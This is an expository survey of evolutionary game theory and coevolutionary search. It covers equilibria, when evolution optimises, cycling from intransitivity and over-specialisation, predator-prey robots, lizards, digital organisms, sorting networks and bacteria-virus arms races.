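The equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is everyone defecting, and the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is equal shares of the population playing rock, paper and scissors. Every game with finitely many strategies has at least one equilibrium, but it may not be good for the players, and selection may not lead to it.

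The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced a stricter idea, the evolutionarily stable strategy. If everyone plays such a strategy, no small group of mutants can invade. For a resident strategy p̂ to be stable, any mutant p must do no better against p̂ than p̂ does against itself. If the two do equally well against p̂, then p̂ must do better against p than p does against itself.

Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable, because a lone cooperator among defectors gets 0 when they get 1. The even mixture of rock, paper and scissors is not stable in this sense, because a mutant that always plays rock and the mixture itself both average 0 against the mixture, and both average 0 against rock. Selection therefore neither removes the mutant nor favors it. The closed loops reflect the same fact, that nothing pulls the population back to equal shares after a disturbance.

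Boone and Piliouras proved that in every symmetric zero-sum game where some equilibrium uses all the strategies, the population returns arbitrarily close to almost any starting point, infinitely often, and a standard measure of its distance from the equilibrium stays constant. If no equilibrium uses all the strategies, those that appear in no equilibrium die out. Elimination and cycling can both occur in one population. If rock-paper-scissors has a fourth strategy that loses to the other three, selection eliminates it, and the remaining three keep cycling. The population has improved by losing its worst strategy, but the remaining three can't be ranked.

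*Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) proves that in a broad class of zero-sum games, each strategy's share of the population, averaged over time, converges to its share in the Nash equilibrium, even if the population never settles. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy's share averages one third, although the population may never be close to an even mix.

These results concern smooth change without mutation, but a real algorithm can reach an equilibrium and then lose it. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, studied two finite populations with mutation and strict equilibria, where any deviation does worse. They proved that a population keeps such an equilibrium for a very long time if mutation is weak enough relative to selection, but can't reliably keep it if mutation is too strong. This matters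 when deciding when to stop the algorithm and which candidate to take. Benford and Lehre note that without a fitness function that rates each candidate by itself, picking the best candidate so far is subjective and takes a lot of computation.

### When does evolution optimise?

The most general answer comes from ecology. In *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996) asked when evolution ends at the maximum of some function of an organism's traits. Many biologists had assumed that it did and had disagreed only about which function.

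The analysis starts from invasion fitness, the measure behind Ray's experiment of placing a parasite among resistant hosts. The invasion fitness ρ(X,E) of a type X in an environment E, which includes all the other organisms, is the average rate at which a few individuals of that type would multiply while still too rare to affect E. If ρ is positive, the newcomer can invade. A resident type always has ρ = 0 in the environment its own population has produced, since otherwise its numbers would still be growing or shrinking. In the replicator equation, the invasion fitness of type i among residents that are all of type j is A(i,j) − A(j,j), which equals A(i,j) in a symmetric zero-sum game.

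An optimisation principle, as they define it, is a function ψ(X) that evolution maximises whatever limits there may be on the available traits. They proved that one exists if and only if

$$\text{sign}\,\rho(X,E) = \text{sign}\,\alpha(\psi(X),E)$$

for some function α that increases with ψ. In words, a single number must sum up everything about a type that determines whether it can invade, and a higher number must help in every environment that a resident population could produce. Metz and colleagues remark that people who justify a fitness measure by its efficiency rarely mention that last condition.

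If invasions form a loop, no function ψ can always be higher for the invader than for the type it invades. Paper can invade rock, scissors can invade paper, and rock can invade scissors, so ψ would have to be higher for paper than for rock, higher for scissors than for paper, and higher for rock than for scissors.

Equivalently, an optimisation principle exists exactly when a single number φ(E) sums up how good the environment E is for invasion. Evolution then minimises φ, because a type that can maintain its numbers in a worse environment can invade its rivals, and the environment is worse once that type has taken over. Metz and colleagues call this a pessimisation or *Verelendung* (immiseration) principle.

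One of their examples is a population of birds that compete for nest sites. Only birds with a site breed, and the more energy a bird gathers, the more young it raises. Suppose there are 100 sites, half of all birds survive the winter, and each nesting bird raises three young. The population levels off at 200 birds in spring, and half of them find a site. A mutant that raises four young multiplies by 5/4 a year while it is rare. Once it has taken over, 250 birds compete for the same 100 sites, and each has only a 40% chance of getting one. The population has climbed a real hidden quantity, the ability to gather energy, but in the long run each bird still leaves just one successor, which is the Red Queen effect.

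Even when an organism's biology is fully known, the quantity evolution maximises can depend on whether crowding kills juveniles, adults or both. Another of their models concerns an organism that can mature early or grow for longer and breed faster as an adult. If crowding kills juveniles and adults at the same rate, evolution maximises the population's growth rate. If it kills only adults, evolution maximises the expected number of offspring in a lifetime. If it kills only juveniles, evolution maximises a third quantity, different from both of these classic measures. With uncrowded death rates of 0.25 for juveniles and 0.5 for adults, their formulas put the best juvenile period at about 3.6, 5.0 and 3.2 time units respectively.

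The proof assumes that mutants are rare, that the resident population is large and that genetics doesn't prevent the best type from arising. Under these assumptions, Metz and colleagues conclude that having such a principle "really is a rather special property". They suspect that it appears so often in the literature because of how researchers build their models. The later journal version, *When does evolution optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 2008), restricts pure optimisation to feedbacks "of a particularly simple kind". Rohr and Loeuille (2022), reviewing more recent work, also report that evolution rarely optimises at the level of either populations or whole ecosystems.

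### Do real games look like spinning tops?

Games can in principle lie anywhere between a pure ranking and a pure cycle, so where chess or StarCraft belongs is an empirical question. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy have a common shape. In their picture, a game's strategies are stacked by skill, and the width at each level shows how much cycling there is among strategies of about equal strength. The stack is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways of losing to everyone. It is widest in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another, and it narrows again towards expert play.

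Czarnecki and colleagues proved part of this. In many games, players can pass information to each other through their moves before the outcome is settled. One can therefore design strategies that identify themselves in their opening moves, look up a prearranged result for that pairing, and then win or lose on purpose. Such strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including long cycles. Tic-tac-toe has room for any pattern among 47 strategies, and Go contains a cycle at least 2^1000 strategies long. No sensible player would use these strategies, though, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that long cycles exist but not that they are concentrated at middling skill.

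Their evidence for the shape itself came from experiments with nine real games, including Connect Four, small versions of Go and Hex, and StarCraft II. For most of these games, they created about 1,000 players, using search programs that looked different numbers of moves ahead and made different random choices, and played them against one another. To measure the width, they found the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, set aside the strategies it used as the top layer, and repeated this with the remaining strategies. A layer's width is the number of strategies in it. All nine games showed the bulge. Several games that theorists invented for study did not, including Blotto, in which players divide a fixed number of units among several battlefields. Blotto's layers keep getting wider as play improves, because a stronger player has to mix over more allocations to remain unpredictable.

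They also tested how many opponents a learner needs to get past the bulge. They started with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, which differed from game to game, nearly all runs reached the best strategy.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 strategies that behave differently, so 1,000 players are a tiny sample, and how they are chosen can affect the shape. The lower half of the spinning-top shape depends partly on search programs that Czarnecki and colleagues built to lose. The StarCraft data came from training DeepMind's AlphaStar, in which later agents learned to beat earlier ones. The early agents therefore look as if they were designed to lose, and Czarnecki and colleagues say the result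 describes AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself.

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) objected that all of these players were artificial, so they analysed over a billion games between humans on two chess servers. They grouped players by rating and measured cycling by the size of the Nash layers and the number of rock-paper-scissors loops. Both measures peaked at middling ratings, roughly where most players are. Sanjaya and colleagues infer that cycles make it hard for people to progress beyond that level. This overlap is weak evidence for their inference, since we would expect most players to have middling ratings anyway. Their method also treats everyone in a rating band as playing a single strategy, which hides any cycles within the band.

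*JiangJun* (2023) found the same bulge in human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) re-analysed 888 AlphaStar agents and "broadly" supports the hypothesis, but its data come from the same training system as the original study, so it adds less evidence than the human games do.

If the picture is right, skill comes closest to being a hidden score among experts and among the very weak. It is least reliable between those levels, where a learner that starts from scratch has to pass. But no finite set of players can show whether a whole game has a hidden score, because, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper, a strategy that seems inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better.

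## Why do coevolving populations go round in circles?

Many populations in coevolutionary training cycle, abandoning a strategy and later returning to it, even though each change along the way succeeded against the opponents of the time. A rock-paper-scissors population under the replicator equation also cycles, but only among strategies that are present from the start. In coevolutionary training, mutation keeps adding new strategies, so a population could in principle keep improving for as long as the program runs. It can cycle instead because the contests are intransitive, meaning that each new strategy can beat the one before it and the first can still beat the last. It can also cycle because it loses skills that its current opponents don't test and has to evolve them again when the opponents change.

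### The intransitive numbers game

Watson and Pollack devised a version of their number game in which the effect of intransitive contests is easy to follow. Each player is a pair of numbers (x, y), and higher numbers are better. When two players meet, only the dimension on which they are closer counts, and the player with the higher number there wins. In symbols, (x₂, y₂) beats (x₁, y₁) if

$$\begin{cases} x_2 > x_1 & \text{when } |x_1-x_2| < |y_1-y_2| \\ y_2 > y_1 & \text{when } |y_1-y_2| < |x_1-x_2| \end{cases}$$

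Suppose a population starts at (2,2), moves to (3,0) and then moves to (0,1).

| Contest | Gap in x | Gap in y | What counts | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0) against (2,2) | 1 | 2 | x | (3,0) |
| (0,1) against (3,0) | 3 | 1 | y | (0,1) |
| (2,2) against (0,1) | 2 | 1 | y | (2,2) |

Each new player beats its predecessor, yet the first player exceeds the last in both numbers. The population has become worse by any sensible standard, even though it won every contest used for selection. In the last row, (2,2) beats (0,1), so one more successful step can take the population back to its starting point.

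*Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) uses the term "coevolutionary intransitivity" for loops of this kind across generations, where each generation beats the one before it but doesn't necessarily beat earlier ones. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang found the same pattern in yeast, where an evolved clone outcompetes a recent ancestor but loses to a distant one. Kumar and colleagues found loops among their Core War programs.

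### Why an intransitive game need not cause cycling

The table shows that a population can go round in a circle, but not that it will. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals worked out what happens on average in about the simplest coevolutionary algorithm possible. It keeps a single player and repeatedly plays it against a randomly changed copy, which replaces the player if it wins.

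They studied games with two numbers per player in which only the differences between the players matter, so the same changes win wherever the player happens to be. One can draw such a game as a disc of possible mutations around the current player and shade those that win. Call the shaded region W. Each successful step is a random point of W, so the average step is the centre of mass of W:

$$c = \frac{1}{|W|}\int_W (x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

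After n successful mutations, the player has moved n·c on average. Because the steps are independent, random deviations from this course grow only with the square root of n. After 100 successful mutations, the drift is 100 times the average step, while the typical deviation is only ten times that of a single step. The long-run outcome therefore depends on where c lies.

If c lies inside the winning region, the player makes steady progress, and the chance that an early player would beat a much later one falls to zero. This happens in the intransitive numbers game. Half of the winning mutations raise both numbers. The other half raise one number and lower the other by more, like both steps in the walk from (2,2) to (0,1). If mutations are equally likely to land anywhere within a distance of 1, the first half add about 0.42 to each number on average and the second half subtract about 0.18. Despite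 the backward steps, the player therefore gains an average of about 0.12 in each number per winning mutation.

If c is exactly at the middle of the disc, the player wanders at random. Winning and losing regions then alternate like six equal slices of a pie, and the three winning slices pull the player equally hard in three directions, so the pulls cancel. The player keeps coming back close to where it has already been, and early players keep beating later ones. Funes and Pujals point out that a perfect balance has zero probability among all possible games, but in a nearly balanced game the drift could take a very long time to show.

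The worst case occurs when the average of the winning steps is itself a losing step. Suppose steps to the north-east and south-east win, but steps due east lose. A lineage that takes the two winning steps about equally often ends up due east of its ancestors, and so loses to them. As it keeps moving east, the chance that it would lose to an early ancestor approaches 1.

A larger population helps only with this last problem. Funes and Pujals analysed an algorithm that makes many mutants, plays them all against one another and moves to the winner. If one winning slice is larger than the others, the winner usually comes from that slice, so the player moves in one direction instead of averaging several. Requiring each new player to beat several of its predecessors has much the same effect. Neither method helps in a perfectly balanced game, where the search remains a random walk however many mutants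 there are. Both also leave the smaller winning slices unexplored, which could matter if they lead to something useful. The full proofs for these larger populations cover only symmetric pies with three sectors.

All of this assumes that the numbers can grow forever. If they have a ceiling, a best player exists, but the algorithm may never reach it, even in the well-behaved numbers game. Suppose the ceiling is 10 for each number and a player is at (9.9, 9.9), again with mutations of up to 1. The player has little room to raise both numbers, so about 19 out of 20 winning mutations raise one slightly and lower the other, usually by much more. The player repeatedly approaches (10, 10) and falls back. Funes and Pujals suggest that making mutations smaller near the edge might help.

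How often a population runs into loops also depends on how varied it is, so a game can contain loops that a population of similar strategies rarely meets. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024) measured intransitivity in simulated populations as they evolved. It quickly dropped to zero in the prisoner's dilemma. It settled at about 1% in the stag hunt, where two players do best by cooperating but each can play safe alone. In chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, it rose quickly, then fell to roughly 10%. Larger mutations left more intransitivity in the stag hunt because they kept the population more diverse.

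### Losing skills that opponents do not test

A population can also go backwards without any loop in the game. This happens when the current opponents test only some of the skills that matter, so there is no selection for the rest. Researchers call this over-specialisation or focusing. In one of the test problems that de Jong and Pollack used, learners and tests are both lists of numbers. Each test covers only the dimension where its own number is highest. A learner passes if its number in that dimension is at least as high, so a higher number never counts against it.

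Suppose the current tests are (4,0), (6,0) and (7,1), all of which measure only the first number. The learner (5,5) passes one of them and (6,2) passes two, so selection favors (6,2), although it is three points lower on the second number and only one point higher on the first. If the tests later include (0,4), (6,2) will fail it, whereas (5,5) would have passed. A skill can also decline without any gain elsewhere. A mutation that damages an untested skill doesn't lower the learner's score, so damage can build up until the skill is tested again.

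De Jong and Pollack made this problem severe on purpose. Their hardest version had five dimensions, and each mutation changed two of them, with a bias towards lowering them, so 86% of the mutations that raised one number lowered another. Populations of 50 learners and 50 tests evolved for 1,000 generations. The researchers tracked a learner's lowest number, which can keep rising only if no dimension falls behind. Two of the four methods they compared on this version neglected at least one dimension, and their learners got worse. The other two had stricter rules for when a new test could replace an old one, and their learners kept improving. In the easiest version, which had two dimensions, tests that measured both and no bias in the mutations, all six methods they tried made some progress. The harm from over-specialisation therefore depends heavily on how many separate skills there are and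 how often improving one damages another.

In experiments with number games, Bucci and Pollack (2003), in *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, found that over-specialisation in a transitive game can do more harm than intransitivity. They also proved that a large class of coevolution problems can be represented as games of comparing lists of numbers, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of the toy problem. Over-specialisation can therefore still cause trouble after a designer has checked that a game contains no rock-paper-scissors loops.

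Over-specialisation can produce cycles as well as decline. Watson and Pollack note that having several dimensions can be enough to make a population oscillate. Once the learners are weak on the second number, tests of that number become the ones they fail. They then improve on the second number, but may get worse on the first as they do.

If a population has lost a skill, a better all-round player exists, and an archive of old opponents can help by continuing to test for that skill. There may be no such player if the game is intransitive. For example, training against an archive of rock, paper and scissors players won't produce a single move that beats all three.

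### Predator and prey robots

Both problems appeared in experiments with Kheperas, which are small wheeled research robots. Nolfi and Floreano's *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* describes evolving predators and prey for a square arena 47 centimetres wide. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree view. The prey could drive twice as fast but had only infrared sensors, which reached three or four centimetres and left gaps at the rear left and rear right. A small neural network turned each robot's sensor readings into wheel speeds, and evolution changed only the numbers in that network.

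Each species had a population of 100. In every generation, each robot competed once against each of the other species' champions from the previous ten generations. The predator won if it touched the prey within 500 time steps (at most 50 seconds on the real robots); otherwise the prey won. The winner scored 1 and the loser 0. The best 20 robots of each species each had five mutated offspring. Nolfi and Floreano ran this for 100 generations and repeated it ten times, in a simulator that they and their colleagues had tested extensively on the Khepera.

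Nolfi and Floreano tested whether the robots had improved by playing the champion of every generation against the opposing champions of all generations. Plotting the results of this comparison can also help detect cycling. Averaged over the ten runs, later champions did no better than earlier ones. In individual runs, performance rose for a while and then suddenly dropped. When they examined the robots' behavior, they found that in every run each species kept switching between two kinds of strategy.

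| | Prey waits near a wall | Prey keeps moving fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Predator chases** | Predator has the advantage | Prey has the advantage |
| **Predator waits and pounces** | Prey has the advantage | Predator has the advantage |

A predator that chases has a good chance against prey that stays still, because the prey can't detect it from every direction. Prey that keeps moving outruns the chaser but is vulnerable to a predator that stays roughly where it is and attacks when the prey comes into the right position. That predator never catches prey that stays still. In each of the four combinations, the losing side can do better by switching, and after four switches both species are back to their original strategies.

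In the best run, the prey evolved fast movement in generation 21, lost it 15 generations later and evolved it again in generations 58 and 98. The predators evolved waiting in generation 10, lost it after 28 generations and evolved it again in generation 57. The prey usually switched first and the predators followed. The pattern was less regular than it looks in the table, because each kind of strategy had many variants and its advantage was only probabilistic.

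Evolution didn't find a predator that could deal with both kinds of prey because a complex general strategy offered little lasting protection: a simple specialist could still beat it. Nolfi and Floreano held their best robots fixed and evolved new opponents from scratch against each one. In the original set-up and in two variations on it, the new opponents soon became almost perfect, even when the fixed robot came from runs in which champions had learned to beat a growing range of rivals. Under these conditions, selection favoured simple strategies that suited the current opponents and that a few mutations could turn into something else.

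Nolfi and Floreano argue that if no general strategy exists, cycling is not a failure, because a strategy that works against the current opponent is the best either species can do. They also suggest that cycling selects for robots whose offspring can switch strategies easily, which would shorten the cycles over time, but they did not test this hypothesis.

Some prey came close to a general strategy. They moved in circles until they detected a predator and then raced away, which could in principle work against both kinds of predator. But because of the gap in their sensors, predators that came from behind on the left or right often got too close before the prey reacted. So the prey may have kept cycling through strategies partly because of their bodies, not just the rules of the contest.

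To test this idea, Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view. In both species, later champions now did better than earlier ones when tested against opposing champions from all generations, although the prey usually won. This is good evidence that the cycling depended on whether each side could refine its current strategy, since a side that couldn't do so could improve only by changing strategy.

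They also tried putting the original robots in five different arenas, some with obstacles. Avoiding obstacles is useful whatever the opponent does, so a sudden change of strategy that destroys this ability should be less likely to succeed. The results were weaker. Average performance rose only slightly, and only during the first 20 generations, though some runs improved substantially. Choosing opponents at random from an archive of all past champions also reduced the cycling.

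*Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, by Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, describes an experiment that evolved the networks controlling physical robots. With 20 networks per species, 25 generations took about 40 hours. Around generation 20, the best prey spun on the spot and dodged when a predator came close. The predators found and approached these prey so quickly that they didn't need to avoid walls. Selection therefore stopped maintaining that ability, and the predators lost it over the next few generations. The prey then went back to driving fast along the walls, and predators that missed them crashed. The 25 generations covered only about one oscillation, so the evidence for repeated cycling comes from the simulations.

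Floreano and colleagues also measured how much the choice of predator affects which prey are fit. In simulation, they tested all 4,194,304 combinations of positive and negative signs for the 22 numbers in the prey's network against nine predator champions, almost 40 million contests. The differences in fitness between prey shrank against some predators and reappeared against others. Some groups of similar prey kept their advantage against all nine predators, while others lost it against particular ones. The researchers infer that groups which lost their advantage would disappear from an evolving population. If so, a trait can vanish because it was useless for a few generations, even if it would soon have become useful again.

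### Lizards and digital prey

The robots had to rediscover their old strategies by mutation. In nature, a cycle can continue without rediscovery if every strategy survives, even in small numbers. The best-known example is the side-blotched lizard in California, which Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported on in 1996. Males have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each color goes with a different way of finding mates. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with several females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely. Yellow males hold no territory, but they look like females and sneak into other males' territories to mate.

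In side-blotched lizards, orange-throated males can take females from blue-throated ones, but they can't guard all of their females, so yellow-throated males do well at their expense. Blue males guard closely enough to keep yellow males away. Each type can therefore spread when it is rare and the type it exploits is common. Over six years in the field, blue was the most successful color first, then orange, then yellow, and blue then began to recover. That is only about one cycle, so the counts alone would be weak evidence that the cycle lasts. Sinervo and Lively also estimated how well each color reproduced as the mix changed, and a model based on these field estimates predicted the oscillation.

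A population that keeps changing its strategy isn't necessarily cycling. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013) evolved digital prey in Avida, the system inspired by Tierra, with and without predators that could also evolve. Prey reproduced when they had found enough food, and predators when they had eaten enough prey, without anyone scoring them. The experiment ran 30 populations under each condition for roughly 19,500 prey generations each.

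Prey that evolved alongside predators tried a much wider range of movement patterns than prey that evolved alone. For part of the time, their behavior did not become more complex, as measured by the share of an organism's actions that depended on what it sensed. They were trying different strategies of similar complexity, as a fleeing animal might zigzag instead of hiding. Even so, the rate at which predators attacked them fell by about a third over the experiment. In 27 of the 30 populations, the prey eventually adopted a faster style of movement and kept it.

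To check for lasting improvement, Wagner and colleagues put predators from the middle of each run with prey from different times. The predators attacked the earliest prey most often and the latest prey least often. Predators also improved over time when tested against prey from the middle of the run. The prey became better at finding food too, apparently because evolution had adapted their ways of sensing and avoiding predators to that task. In new environments without predators, prey that had evolved with predators usually outcompeted prey that had evolved without them.

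## When does an arms race produce lasting improvement?

In an arms race, each side adapts to the other's adaptations, and later candidates beat earlier opponents as well as current ones. Wagner and colleagues' digital prey improved in this way, whereas Nolfi and Floreano's robots mostly cycled through the same strategies. Designers who use coevolution usually hope for an arms race, so they need to know what conditions produce one.

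*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) lists several possible outcomes of an arms race. One lineage may drive the other to extinction, as the hyper-parasites did to the parasites in Tierra. One may reach its optimum and so prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may settle where neither can gain from a small change, as flowers and bees may have done. Or the race may cycle continuously. Improvement can therefore stop even if neither side has lost. Dawkins and Krebs did not claim that arms races cause most evolutionary change.

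### Which side gets ahead?

Dawkins and Krebs also proposed the life-dinner principle to explain why one side may pull ahead. A rabbit that fails to escape a fox dies, while the fox only misses a meal if it fails to catch the rabbit. Genes that make rabbits lose races should therefore disappear faster than genes that make foxes lose them, which should keep the prey ahead.

McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, turned the argument into a mathematical model and found that other factors easily override it. In the model, each predator makes a attacks per unit of time, and a share p of them succeed. With N_x prey and N_y predators, each prey animal faces aN_y/N_x attacks. Prey die from other causes at the rate μ_x and predators at the rate μ_y. Predators also starve at the rate b/(ap), so a high b means that they cope badly with failed hunts.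 The expected lifespans, which stand for fitness, are

$$W_{\text{prey}} = \frac{1}{\mu_x + a p\,N_y/N_x}, \qquad W_{\text{predator}} = \frac{1}{\mu_y + b/(ap)}$$

Selection is stronger on the side whose lifespan grows by the larger percentage when p shifts slightly in its favor. That side is the prey only if

$$b < (ap)^2\cdot\frac{N_y}{N_x}\cdot\frac{\mu_y}{\mu_x}$$

Suppose a predator makes one attack per unit of time, half of all attacks succeed, both background death rates are 1, and b is 0.1. If there are as many predators as prey, selection is twice as strong on the prey. If there are ten prey for every predator, selection is 3.5 times as strong on the predators, because each prey animal now rarely meets a predator. Dawkins had described this effect too, as the rare-enemy principle, but nobody seems to have weighed the two principles against each other in a formal model. Since prey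 usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, the life-dinner principle holds only when other things are equal.

In a second model, McLean and colleagues gave each animal a running speed and let the faster one win. The gap between the two species often settled at a constant size while both kept getting faster. The predators' success rate then stays flat, as in the Red Queen effect, although both species would easily beat their ancestors. Such progress is easy in this model because more speed helps against every opponent and has no drawbacks.

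It also shows that when the two sides are badly matched, selection on speed weakens for both, including the one that is behind. If d is the difference between the average speeds, measured in standard deviations, the effect of a small gain in speed on the chance of winning is proportional to e^(−d²/4). At a gap of four standard deviations, this effect is less than 2% of what it is when the averages are equal.

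### Sorting networks and evolving tests

To show that evolving opponents cause improvement, an experiment needs a control, such as the same population with no opponents or with opponents that don't evolve. *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990), an early example, compared two ways of evolving sorting networks.

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two given positions if they are in the wrong order. The network must sort the numbers whatever order they start in, and the aim is to use as few comparisons as possible. For 16 numbers, the record fell from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969. Later in 1969, Green found a network with 60, which was still the best known when Hillis wrote.

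Hillis evolved populations of 65,536 sorting networks for up to 5,000 generations. Each network had a place on a grid and mated with others nearby. Most of the best networks known begin with the same 32 comparisons, so Hillis included these in every initial genome and let the rest evolve. In the control version, a network's fitness was the percentage of random inputs it sorted correctly. The best network from this version had 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 record.

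Hillis saw two problems. The population got stuck on reasonable solutions that it couldn't improve without first making them worse. And after a few generations, almost every network passed most of the tests, so the tests provided little information about which networks were better.

In the second version, the tests evolved too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 inputs, and its fitness was the number of those inputs that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. This produced a network with 61 comparisons, four fewer than the control and one more than Green's. Populations with fixed fitness criteria tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but those with evolving tests did not, even after tens of thousands. If many networks shared a flaw, the tests that exposed it spread, and the flawed networks lost their advantage.

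Sorting has an objective standard, which helps explain why the improvement could last. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort any numbers, so 65,536 tests are enough to check a 16-input network. Once a network passes them all, no parasite can beat it. The parasites change only how efficiently the search finds flaws, not the goal of the search.

As evidence for coevolution, the result is suggestive but thin. Hillis gave the best network from each version and wrote that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but not how many runs there were or how much they varied. Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, but did not report those results in detail. Some of the gain might therefore have come from having more varied tests. (Neither version could have beaten Green's record, because the shortest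 network that a genome could describe had 60 comparisons.)

Pagie and Mitchell made a similar comparison, with 100 runs of each version, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*. Their candidates were rules for updating a ring of 149 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. All cells change at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its own current value and those of its three neighbors on either side. A good rule eventually sets every cell to whichever value was in the majority at the start. This is difficult because each update uses the values of only seven cells, so the rule has to pass information around the ring.

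The two versions differed only in whether the starting patterns were random or evolving. The best kind of strategy appeared in 2 of the 100 runs with random patterns and in 86 of the 100 with evolving ones.

Pagie and Mitchell also found a mechanism that helps explain the difference. Many rules evolved a middling strategy of finding a solid block of identical symbols and letting it spread. This often works on random patterns, because a long block of 1s is more likely where 1s are common. But the evolving patterns came to include deceptive blocks, such as a run of 1s in a ring of mostly 0s, which are rare in a random sample. Rules that relied on blocks then failed, and selection favored more sophisticated ones.

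The gap between 2 and 86 probably overstates how much coevolution helps in general. Many of the random patterns had a lopsided majority, and the middling strategy does fairly well on those. Pagie and Mitchell also found evidence that exploitation can make the best strategies less general, since rules may adapt to the peculiar patterns they meet. Their set-up had two features that discouraged cycling. First, a pattern that fooled a rule earned more credit the more lopsided its majority was, so evolution didn't simply produce near-ties that no rule could classify. Second, both populations lived on a grid. In earlier work, Pagie and Hogeweg had found that constantly mixing up the grid led to cycles in which the patterns switched between mostly 0s and mostly 1s, while the rules switched between always answering 0 and always answering 1. Without the mixing, different types could survive in different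 places, and good general rules evolved.

### Viruses that evolve with their hosts

Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010) ran the same kind of control with living organisms, the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. They started twelve cultures from identical stocks and moved a sample of each to fresh medium every two days, twelve times. In six cultures, they transferred bacteria and viruses together, so both could evolve. In the other six, they transferred only the viruses and added ancestral bacteria each time, so the viruses were always adapting to the same host.

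By the end, the coevolved viruses were about twice as far from their ancestor genetically as the controls, with an average distance of 22.7 against 11.1. They had mutations at an average of about 53 sites, compared with about 38. The extra changes were concentrated in four genes whose proteins probably help the virus attach to bacteria. A higher mutation rate or a smaller population would have affected the whole genome, so selection for infecting the changing hosts is the better explanation.

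Faster change isn't necessarily improvement, since a cycling population also changes quickly. Infection tests by Paterson and colleagues provide better evidence. Viruses that had evolved on the fixed host could not infect any of the coevolved bacteria tested, whereas the coevolved viruses could infect some of them. *Bacteria-phage coevolution and the emergence of generalist pathogens* reports that, in the same species, viruses that could infect many kinds of host were more likely to emerge during coevolution than when viruses had to adapt to new hosts that didn't evolve.

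The coevolved viruses, however, improved in different directions, varying in how many bacteria they could infect and in which ones. Genetic differences between cultures accounted for 45% of all the variation among the coevolved viruses, but only 6% among those that had adapted to a fixed host, where all six cultures produced much the same virus.

Laboratory arms races can also be short. According to the review *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, early experiments with *E. coli* lasted only 0.5 to 1.5 cycles, where in each cycle the bacteria evolve resistance and the virus then evolves to overcome it. The race stopped once the bacteria had changed the surface molecules the virus attaches to in a way the virus could not evolve to overcome. This resembles Dawkins and Krebs's second ending, in which one side's success prevents the other from progressing.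 *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* describes the arms race even in *Pseudomonas fluorescens* as a feature of the early stages of coevolution, when more resistant bacteria and more infectious viruses repeatedly take over.

Experiments conflict on whether more varied opponents keep an arms race going, so variety alone doesn't reliably produce one. Betts, Gray and colleagues, in *High parasite diversity accelerates host adaptation and diversification*, found that a more diverse set of viruses shifted bacteria from fluctuating selection towards an arms race, in which mutations that gave general resistance took over. Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, evolved the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with one or two variants of a virus and found that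 the greater diversity constrained the arms race.

### Digital parasites with a memory

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) could separate the possible causes more thoroughly because its organisms were programs in Avida. A host needed resources to reproduce, and it obtained them by performing at least one of nine logic functions. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed the same function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. A host could therefore escape by switching to a function that the parasites around it lacked.

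The researchers measured a function's complexity by the smallest number of NAND operations needed to compute it, NAND being the only logic operation that the programs had built in. The simplest functions need one NAND and the most complex, EQU, needs five. EQU tests whether two inputs are equal, and the shortest Avida program for it requires nearly 20 instructions that work together precisely. Hosts began with one of the simplest functions and got no extra resources for performing harder ones. The researchers ran several versions of the experiment, most of them with about 50 populations:

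| Version | Parasites | Complexity of the hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Coevolution | Evolved along with the hosts | Highest; EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations |
| No parasites | None | Low; EQU evolved in none of 50 |
| Cured | Removed halfway through | Between the first two |
| Frozen | Kept the same mix of types throughout | Between the first two |
| Replayed | Changed as in an earlier run, whatever the hosts did | Between the first two |
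| Challenge | One mutant parasite against one mutant host at a time | About the same as with no parasites |

Zaman and colleagues judged an arms race insufficient to explain the evolution of complex functions, although it seems the natural explanation. A complex function gives no general protection, because any parasite that performs it can infect the host. The two populations could have cycled between two easy functions instead, and the first new function that hosts evolved was nearly always the other one with a complexity of 1.

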